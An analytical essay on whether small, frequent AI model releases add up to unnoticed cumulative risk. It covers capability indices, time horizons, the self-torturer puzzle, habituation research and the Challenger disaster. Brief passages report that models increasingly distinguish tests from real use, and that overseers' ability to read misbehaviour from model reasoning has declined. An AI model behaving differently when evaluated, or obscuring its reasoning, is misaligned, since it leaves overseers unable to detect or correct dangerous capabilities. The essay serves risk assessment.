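# Small steps in AI capability: whether incremental releases hide cumulative risk

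## What is the worry about small steps in AI capability?

AI companies release their most capable models in quick succession, and each usually improves modestly on the last. Critics worry that this pattern hides danger because people accept each step when it is small and the previous one did no visible harm, so precautions never catch up with what the technology can do in total. This is usually called the "boiling frog" problem, after the doubtful story that a frog will sit in slowly heating water until it dies. Some developers hold the opposing view that releasing models step by step lets everyone learn while mistakes still do little harm.

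### One chain of releases

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model to report the model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on 12 November 2025, describes the safeguards for GPT-5's successor as "largely the same" as before. OpenAI also checked whether the new models came near the capability level it calls High, at which its policy requires stricter safeguards. It concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, "like their GPT-5 predecessor models". OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and it applied the same safeguards to GPT-5.1.

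GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is worded much like the card before it. It again calls the approach to safety "largely the same", and again gives the models no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement, "like their predecessor models". Most test results in the two cards are comparisons with an earlier model. For instance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment and hateful language, and about as well at resisting users who try to trick it into breaking its rules. OpenAI also tested the models' abilities against the High level itself, so resemblance to earlier models was not its only ground for release.

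Over the same months, OpenAI released a parallel line of models for programming. It judged GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to be stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but below High. In November it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but still below High. In December it described GPT-5.2-Codex's abilities as "significantly stronger" and again rated the model below High.

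In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model to carry the matching protections, although the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still describes the overall approach as "similar to previous models". In the middle of the year, OpenAI reported "a meaningful step up" in cybersecurity with GPT-5.6, still within High. In September, it added monitoring for misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra itself whenever outside users have the model work with tools.

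OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, but it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed twelve weeks later, as High. Yet in the system cards for both models, OpenAI described its overall approach to safety as much like its earlier one. It did add protections during that period, and someone who thinks small steps are safe could see the same events as a success.

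### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure for a model's size or the computing power behind it, so the boundary moves as the technology progresses. A model that stays the same can therefore leave the frontier as other models become more capable.

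Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that developed it, to everyone or to chosen users. A developer that runs a released model on its own computers can still replace or withdraw it. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). That report is a survey of the science by 96 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries.

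Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which precautions. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such commitments are voluntary. The precautions, called safeguards, are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and cutting off a programming model's internet access while it works.

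These policies link safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which stricter safeguards become necessary. One example is OpenAI's High threshold, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk without specifying the risk itself. The paper contrasts AI with American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Most AI developers set no such figure for themselves.

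The aviation figure is a limit on absolute risk, the whole risk that something poses. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds compared with a baseline, which is the situation or model chosen for comparison. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and leave little data for estimating absolute risk. Experiments can measure how much risk a model adds. In an early study of chatbots from 2023, cited in Bengio's 2025 report, people with only internet access found information relevant to biological weapons about as often as people who also had an AI model, so the marginal risk over the internet looked small. But the result depends on the baseline, and a developer may choose the technology of 2023, its own previous model or a rival's model.

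### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the argument about small steps runs as follows.

1. Each new model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor.
2. People, and the rules they follow, judge the new model against that predecessor.
3. They take the absence of disaster so far as evidence that the next model will be safe.
4. Precautions therefore follow the size of the latest step and not the total that the steps have reached.

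If all this holds, cumulative risk (the total after a series of steps) can pass a level that nobody would have accepted in one jump. According to Bengio's 2025 report, each improvement may raise marginal risk only slightly, but if these small additions continue without limit, their sum may become large, and a developer could release an unacceptably dangerous technology without ever having decided to. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same outcome for the whole industry, in which each model may appear incrementally safe while the combined risks from AI development become unacceptable.

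How fast total risk grows depends on what counts as a small step. It can grow linearly if each release is allowed to add the same amount of risk, but exponentially if each is allowed to add a fixed percentage to the risk of the one before. At ten per cent a release, ten releases multiply the original risk by about 2.6, and twenty by about 6.7. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth where developers use existing models as the baseline, and calls the practice a "slippery slope", especially for models with public weights.

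A step can also be small by one measure and large by another. The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The model behind it at the time, Opus 4.5, was an ordinary improvement on earlier versions. Yet the tool seemed to users to have become much more capable all at once, because a gradual gain in programming skill had made it good enough to do much of a software developer's work. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, the first premise may hold for test scores but not for what people can do with the model.

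### Three claims that need different evidence

The phrase "boiling frog" runs together several ideas, which can be true or false independently of one another.

One worry is that people fail to notice slow change, or notice it and get used to it. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect in which small increases in risk "go unnoticed" but accumulate. Ziosi and colleagues similarly fear that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Finding out whether people and organisations really behave this way requires evidence from psychology and the history of accidents, which system cards don't provide.

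The claim about baselines applies even when reviewers pay full attention. A reviewer might read every test result carefully but be instructed to approve any model that adds little risk compared with the last one. She would then approve each model in a long series, even if she knew exactly how high the total risk was at every point. Williams and colleagues also describe this effect, writing that companies "may deem a small increase in marginal risk to be acceptable" and that the increases could accumulate. In this case the fault lies in the instructions, so the relevant evidence is the text of safety frameworks and the comparisons that developers actually make.

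Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. In its system cards, OpenAI reports how well an overseer can tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model is misbehaving. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking but somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking, so a comparison with GPT-5.2 Thinking alone would have hidden the longer-term decline. OpenAI published both comparisons and suspected that flaws in the tests accounted for part of the decline. In September 2026, it reported a further decline on this measure from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

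Comparing models across many releases also gets harder when the tests change. OpenAI moved to tougher tests for harmful content after its models scored almost perfectly on the old ones. For GPT-5.4 it replaced its test of resistance to trickery, though it also ran the new version on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The cards often build on one another. On its page *Deployment safety*, OpenAI lists the card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. This avoids repetition, but it also makes the previous model's card the natural place to start reading.

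A model's record of causing no visible harm is some evidence that it is not dangerous, if a dangerous model would probably have done such harm by now. How much that record tells us about the next model depends on how soon harm would show and how closely the two models resemble each other. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the world has not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of models with public weights, and warns that "this absence should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". Taken literally, that warning goes too far. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for caution in their 2026 report. Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly compared with the growth of capabilities, and models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

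The distinction matters because fixing one fault may leave the others in place. A company could track cumulative change by comparing every model with the technology of 2023, while its staff still assumed that the next release would be as harmless as the last twenty. Or its staff could be alarmed and still approve the next model, because the policy required them to check only whether it was much more dangerous than a rival's.

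### The main reply

Defenders of gradual release agree that the steps are small and see this as an advantage. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that steady progress gives society time to adapt before the stakes rise. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment. It also concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

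## How large are the steps, and how far have they added up?

Researchers need a common scale to test whether each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, because developers replace tests that have become too easy. The research group Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number.

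### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch assumes that scores on a benchmark rise along an S-shaped curve as models become more capable. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d))), where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent. Epoch fits the curves to all the results together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested mostly on different benchmarks.

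The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In theory, a ten-point rise is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch warns that developers can inflate a score by tuning the model to do well on particular benchmarks. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being very capable in its field, so a model that was dangerous in one narrow way might go unnoticed.

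The best score among ordinary models rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023 to February 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up on three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

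Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. The median of the twelve gains from one record to the next was about 2.2 points, and the smallest was 0.3. Together the gains came to 26 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The newest scores are higher still. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, gives about 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that its score is a single data point.

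### Small differences that add up

Three models from the index show how a series of doubtful differences can add up to a clear one.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |

Each score's interval is Epoch's estimate of its uncertainty. The intervals of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, as do those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but o1's interval is entirely below o3's. A reader who compared only adjacent models might have judged each step too small to be sure of and missed a clear improvement over four months.

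One model may be better than another even when their intervals overlap. If the errors in the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, there would be about an 88 per cent chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was really better than o1, about a 92 per cent chance that o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an over 99.9 per cent chance that o3 was better than o1. These figures are rough, since Epoch fits all the scores together and some of the intervals are lopsided, but the newer model was probably better in each case. When intervals do not overlap, the difference is probably real, but it may not matter in practice.

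Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026 so that it could compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower. A gain of only a few points can therefore be almost certainly real.

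### The puzzle of the self-torturer

Someone who sees every step clearly can still end up somewhere they would never have chosen to go. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has a zero setting and a thousand higher ones, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to go up one, but he can never go back down. Each offer looks worth taking, but if he takes them all, he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

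This can happen even if the man is careful and knows from the start how painful the highest settings are. His mistake is to decide each week by comparing two neighbouring settings, because going on always looks better in that comparison. Quinn's solution is for him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there.

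AI differs from the puzzle in some ways. Few people think that every further gain in capability makes the world worse, as every further setting eventually does for the man. The steps are also easier to detect, as the odds for o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 suggest. And a developer can go back by withdrawing a model, unless it has published the weights. But the choice has the same structure. A company that earns money from each release and weighs only the risk that the release adds can have a good reason for every step and still end up in a position it has no good reason to accept.

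### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80 per cent reliability, which are much shorter.

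On this measure too, the steps in 2025 were modest. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The two steps were gains of about 20 and 25 per cent, which together make nearly 50 per cent in four months. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes, so the two estimates for o3 differ by as much as the step from o3 to Grok 4. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, roughly three times o3's horizon seven months earlier. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators, discusses this figure.

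The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. It found no "very large jumps" in 2025, despite big increases in training scale. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but a company that released a model every month would lengthen it by only about 19 per cent each time.

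In 2026 the measure began to run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January but found that few remained that the newest models could not do. In April the journalist Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In November METR extended the measure again with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The title of the new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

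In the November results, growth remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where success depends on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A release can therefore improve a model's programming much more than its judgment about what is worth programming.

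The shortage of hard tasks also makes it difficult to show that a step was small. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR described the results as consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", and some evidence from Anthropic supported that description. But because the tests did not establish an upper limit, the results would also be consistent with a larger advance.

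### More releases, smaller steps

The size of a step depends on how often companies release models as well as on how fast they improve them. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a company would gain 14 points per release if it released annually and just over one point per release if it released monthly. Small steps are not evidence of slow progress, because a company can make its steps smaller by releasing more often.

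Releases were frequent in 2026. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November). Epoch's data include seven Anthropic models released between 5 February and 24 July. METR published its findings on Mythos 5 on 9 June, on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten to twelve weeks apart. Some of these models were cheaper or smaller versions that did not advance the frontier, so there were fewer steps in capability than releases.

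### Steps that were not small

Some releases do not fit the first premise. GPT-6 Astra scored about eight points more on Epoch's index than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. At the usual trend, that gain would take about seven months. OpenAI called the model "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and concluded that it met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the level above High. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent. Because Astra reached the maximum score, the test could not measure how much further its ability went.

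Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor on the firm's own general index, but only tied with Claude Fable 5.1. The release was a large step for OpenAI, but it did not raise the best score among publicly available models.

The size of the step to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is harder to measure. Anthropic limited access to chosen users because it thought the model's hacking ability was such a big advance. Epoch's public data include no Mythos model. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, but its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online note *Epoch AI*. Limited access also means that the public sees a different series of steps from people with access. METR was able to compare Mythos 5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and found the advance roughly on trend.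 Among the publicly available Anthropic models in Epoch's data, the best score rose from 157.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in twelve days.

Averages can also hide large changes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record on Epoch's index by 2.8 points in November 2025, an ordinary gain. But it made double-digit gains on some tests over models only weeks older, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

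### Steady progress with sudden effects

A model can also improve at a steady rate and still become useful, or dangerous, quite suddenly, as the S-shaped curves behind Epoch's index illustrate. If a benchmark's curve has a steepness of 0.4, a two-point gain on the index raises a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent when the benchmark's difficulty matches the model's capability. On an easier benchmark, where the model already scores 95 per cent, the same gain adds less than three percentage points.

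The effect is stronger on long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If errors are independent and the model cannot repair them, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step task about once in twenty attempts. At 99 per cent it will succeed in more than a third of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent in nine out of ten. An improvement of about three percentage points per step therefore turns a tool that usually fails the whole task into one that usually completes it. The change will be less abrupt for models that catch their own mistakes, because they can finish the task without getting every step right first time.

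Competition has similar turning points. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result. A computer rated 250 points below a grandmaster should score about 19 per cent against that player, and one rated 250 points above should score about 81 per cent. At a steady gain of 50 points a year, roughly the long-run average for chess programs, the computer would go from usually losing to usually winning in ten years. The program improves no faster in the year it draws level than in any other year, but from then on the grandmaster should lose more often than win.

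Recent AI systems have made this kind of change much faster. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch's index normally rises by about seven points in that time.

A sudden effect can be predictable. A chess fan could have used ratings to predict the decade in which computers would overtake grandmasters. But that forecast requires a good measure of the ability and a known level at which the outcome changes, and nobody has both for most dangerous abilities. High scores also don't mean that a model has crossed every practical threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest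 index scores.

Critics also doubt that anyone can measure the size of a step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on the Celsius scale for temperature. If so, a phrase such as "small increment" has no fixed meaning. Epoch's claim that its scale is linear doesn't fully answer this, because Epoch adds that the things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. But the objection mostly leaves the ranking of models intact. It casts more doubt on the claim that o3 was a small improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on the claim that o3 was better than o1.

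### Which releases were small?

With that reservation, the index can separate ordinary steps from unusual ones.

| Step | Time between | Gain in points | Do the 90% intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 10 weeks | 1.0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 6 weeks | 1.8 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 weeks | 2.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4 weeks | 3.7 | No |
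| Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 12 days | 4.8 | Yes, barely |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 2 months | about 8 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | about 2 months | about 8 | – |

The steps within the Claude Opus 4 series and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol fit the description of small steps well. GPT-5.2 is a doubtful case. Its system card read much like GPT-5.1's, but the model scored clearly higher than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-5.1 had scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 was a large step for the public but apparently an ordinary one for people who already had access to Mythos Preview.

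Most releases up to the summer of 2026 were only slightly better than the model before by this measure, but in the autumn OpenAI and Anthropic each gained about eight points in a single step, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. After its own tests, METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable results, though it thought the model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

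## Do people and organisations stop noticing change that comes gradually?

Real frogs mostly do notice when water warms slowly. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a healthy frog in slowly warming water tried to escape at about 25 °C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed where it was. A few experimenters of the time reported that even healthy frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough. But the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who long studied how much heat amphibians can bear, said the legend is wrong because a frog becomes more active as the water warms and jumps out if it can.

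The evidence about people is more mixed. It comes from laboratory experiments, billions of social media posts and the history of one accident. The experiment that best fits the idea that people stop noticing gradual change can no longer be relied on.

### An experiment its co-author no longer believes

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of a jar holding about ten dollars in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants approved or rejected each estimate, and anyone who approved one signed a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the truth. For half the participants, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. After that, both groups judged the same inflated estimates.

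In the first study, which had 76 participants, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24 per cent. Participants earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 for approving a bad one. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents and cost them 50 cents in fines on average, so they had little financial reason to approve it.

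In another version, 74 participants made their own estimates after watching the earlier ones rise. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. If those numbers are right, the gradual rise changed how much money people thought was in the jar, though it moved them little more than a quarter of the way to $14. In a third version, the researchers paid 65 people $1 for each correct verdict. Approvals fell to 19 per cent in the gradual group and 3 per cent in the abrupt group, so people who were paid to be accurate caught most of the inflated estimates in both groups.

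None of these figures is strong evidence now. Max Bazerman reported in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, and that the replication did not confirm the original result. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He said he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he did not have the raw data.

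Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an internal investigation that followed allegations of fraud in her research (GBH News, 2025). She denies any misconduct, according to *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025). Bazerman says he gave up the paper's claims because the replication failed, which would count against the result even if every number in the paper were genuine.

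*The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people's misconduct can grow by small steps, because they find ways to excuse each slightly larger offence. But excusing one's own misconduct is different from failing to notice, as an inspector might, that someone else's standards have slipped. The worry about AI releases is mostly about this failure to notice.

### Weather that people stop mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied gradual change outside the laboratory. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They then compared the counts with local temperatures, measured against a fixed 1981–1990 average. Temperatures had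 changed more in some places and seasons than in others since then, so they could ask whether unusual temperatures drew less comment where people had already experienced them for years.

People commented less on unusual weather when it recurred year after year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five years of similar cold. Comment on hot, humid weather faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise. The researchers concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years back.

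People could stop mentioning unusual weather because they have adapted and no longer mind it. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of repeated exposure. People had stopped remarking on the conditions without becoming happier in them, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect, though they describe the frog story as "apocryphal".

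The team combined its estimate with climate projections for a future of high emissions. In those projections, the United States becomes far hotter over the century than it was in 1981–2010, but about 26 per cent of years would still seem cooler than normal because people would compare them with the temperatures they had recently got used to.

Still, a count of tweets measures what people find worth mentioning. Someone can know that winters have changed and see no reason to post about it again. The study also covers only average temperatures, and the researchers suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to.

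### The same trend as a curve or as a series of events

Gradual change may be easier to notice if it is shown differently. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes experiments that Liu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, which used to freeze hard enough for skating but had not done so for several years in a row. Residents who might have overlooked a slow rise in temperature felt the loss of skating.

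Researchers showed more than 700 people the climate history of a fictional town. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures, and others saw a record of whether the lake froze each year. The two datasets had matching correlations, so the underlying trend was equally strong in both. People who saw the freeze record thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature graph did. They even thought the town's temperature had changed more, although they had not seen the temperatures.

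People who saw the freeze record rated the impact higher than people who saw the temperatures, by an average of 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 61 per cent of the time. The effect is real, but many people recognised the trend in the temperature graph too.

In a further experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift than those who saw a curve, and they agreed more closely on when it happened. The researchers call the shift an "illusion" because the trend was gradual, which makes the result harder to interpret than the title suggests. The experiment shows that people react more strongly to a series of events than to a curve. But there was no correct answer to compare their reactions with, so it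 cannot show whether the people who saw the curve reacted too little or the others too much.

Capability thresholds similarly turn gradual change into a distinct event. A model's skill at hacking may rise smoothly, but OpenAI either treats the model as High in cybersecurity or does not, and the first High rating is easy to notice. The disadvantage is that the ratings don't show growth below the threshold. Someone who read only OpenAI's ratings of its programming models in late 2025, all of them below High, would have seen no change, just as a skater who checks only whether a lake freezes each winter would miss that it freezes a little later each time.

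### Near misses that feel like successes

People can also see a warning clearly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to assess a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

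Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, described in their online companion, all participants received data about failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who did were more willing to choose the riskier option. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of it.

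If the same happens in an AI company, asking its staff for better probability estimates would not solve the problem. A reviewer might estimate the same ten per cent chance of a serious accident for each release and grow more comfortable with it each time nothing happened. Tinsley later wrote that organisations can prevent disasters by learning from near misses, but often do not. She blames poor leadership in some cases and basic psychology in others.

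Even someone without these biases would need to interpret a near miss carefully. An O-ring that erodes but holds is evidence both that the seal can survive some damage and that something is damaging it.

### The Challenger O-rings

That example comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to describe how an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because no accident followed. Wright (2025) writes in *Normalization of Deviance* that firm rules eventually come to seem like suggestions.

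The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage either ring. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them, inspected the rings after each flight from which the boosters were recovered.

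| Flight | What inspectors found | How Thiokol and NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | They blamed gaps in the protective putty, and Thiokol changed how it applied the putty |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | They accepted some erosion, because a ring in a test had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
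| April 1985 | One primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Each decision changed the standard for the next one. In 1981 any erosion was an anomaly that needed explaining. By 1984 the question was whether the erosion stayed within a limit, and in 1985 engineers were arguing about gas that had already passed the first seal. By then, engineers expected to find damage that would have alarmed the designers.

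Vaughan traces the same sequence again and again. Engineers found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. The successful flight became part of the evidence at the next review. The signs were mixed, because some flights came back with no damage after earlier ones had a lot.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked the reasoning behind this. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion reached only about a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

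Some people did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of life. The evening before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 °F (12 °C). NASA managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnie Thompson continued to argue against launching, but their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also opposed the launch and refused to sign the approval.

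The engineers' limit of 53 °F had a weakness too, because it was the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had got past the primary rings. Even the people who wanted to stop the launch used the worst condition the shuttle had survived as their standard. They also had trouble proving that cold was the cause, because gas had blown past a ring on a warm day.

Almost everyone in this story noticed the damage. Inspectors measured it to a thousandth of an inch, and engineers discussed it in formal reviews for years. The history strongly supports the idea that people can reinterpret gradual change until it seems normal, but gives little support to the idea that they stop perceiving it. Vaughan emphasises that most of the people involved believed they were following the rules. The presidential commission put more blame on management, and concluded that Thiokol's managers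 had reversed the recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations can be true, with years of accepted damage making the engineers' case harder to argue and commercial pressure making managers less willing to listen.

### "It worked last time"

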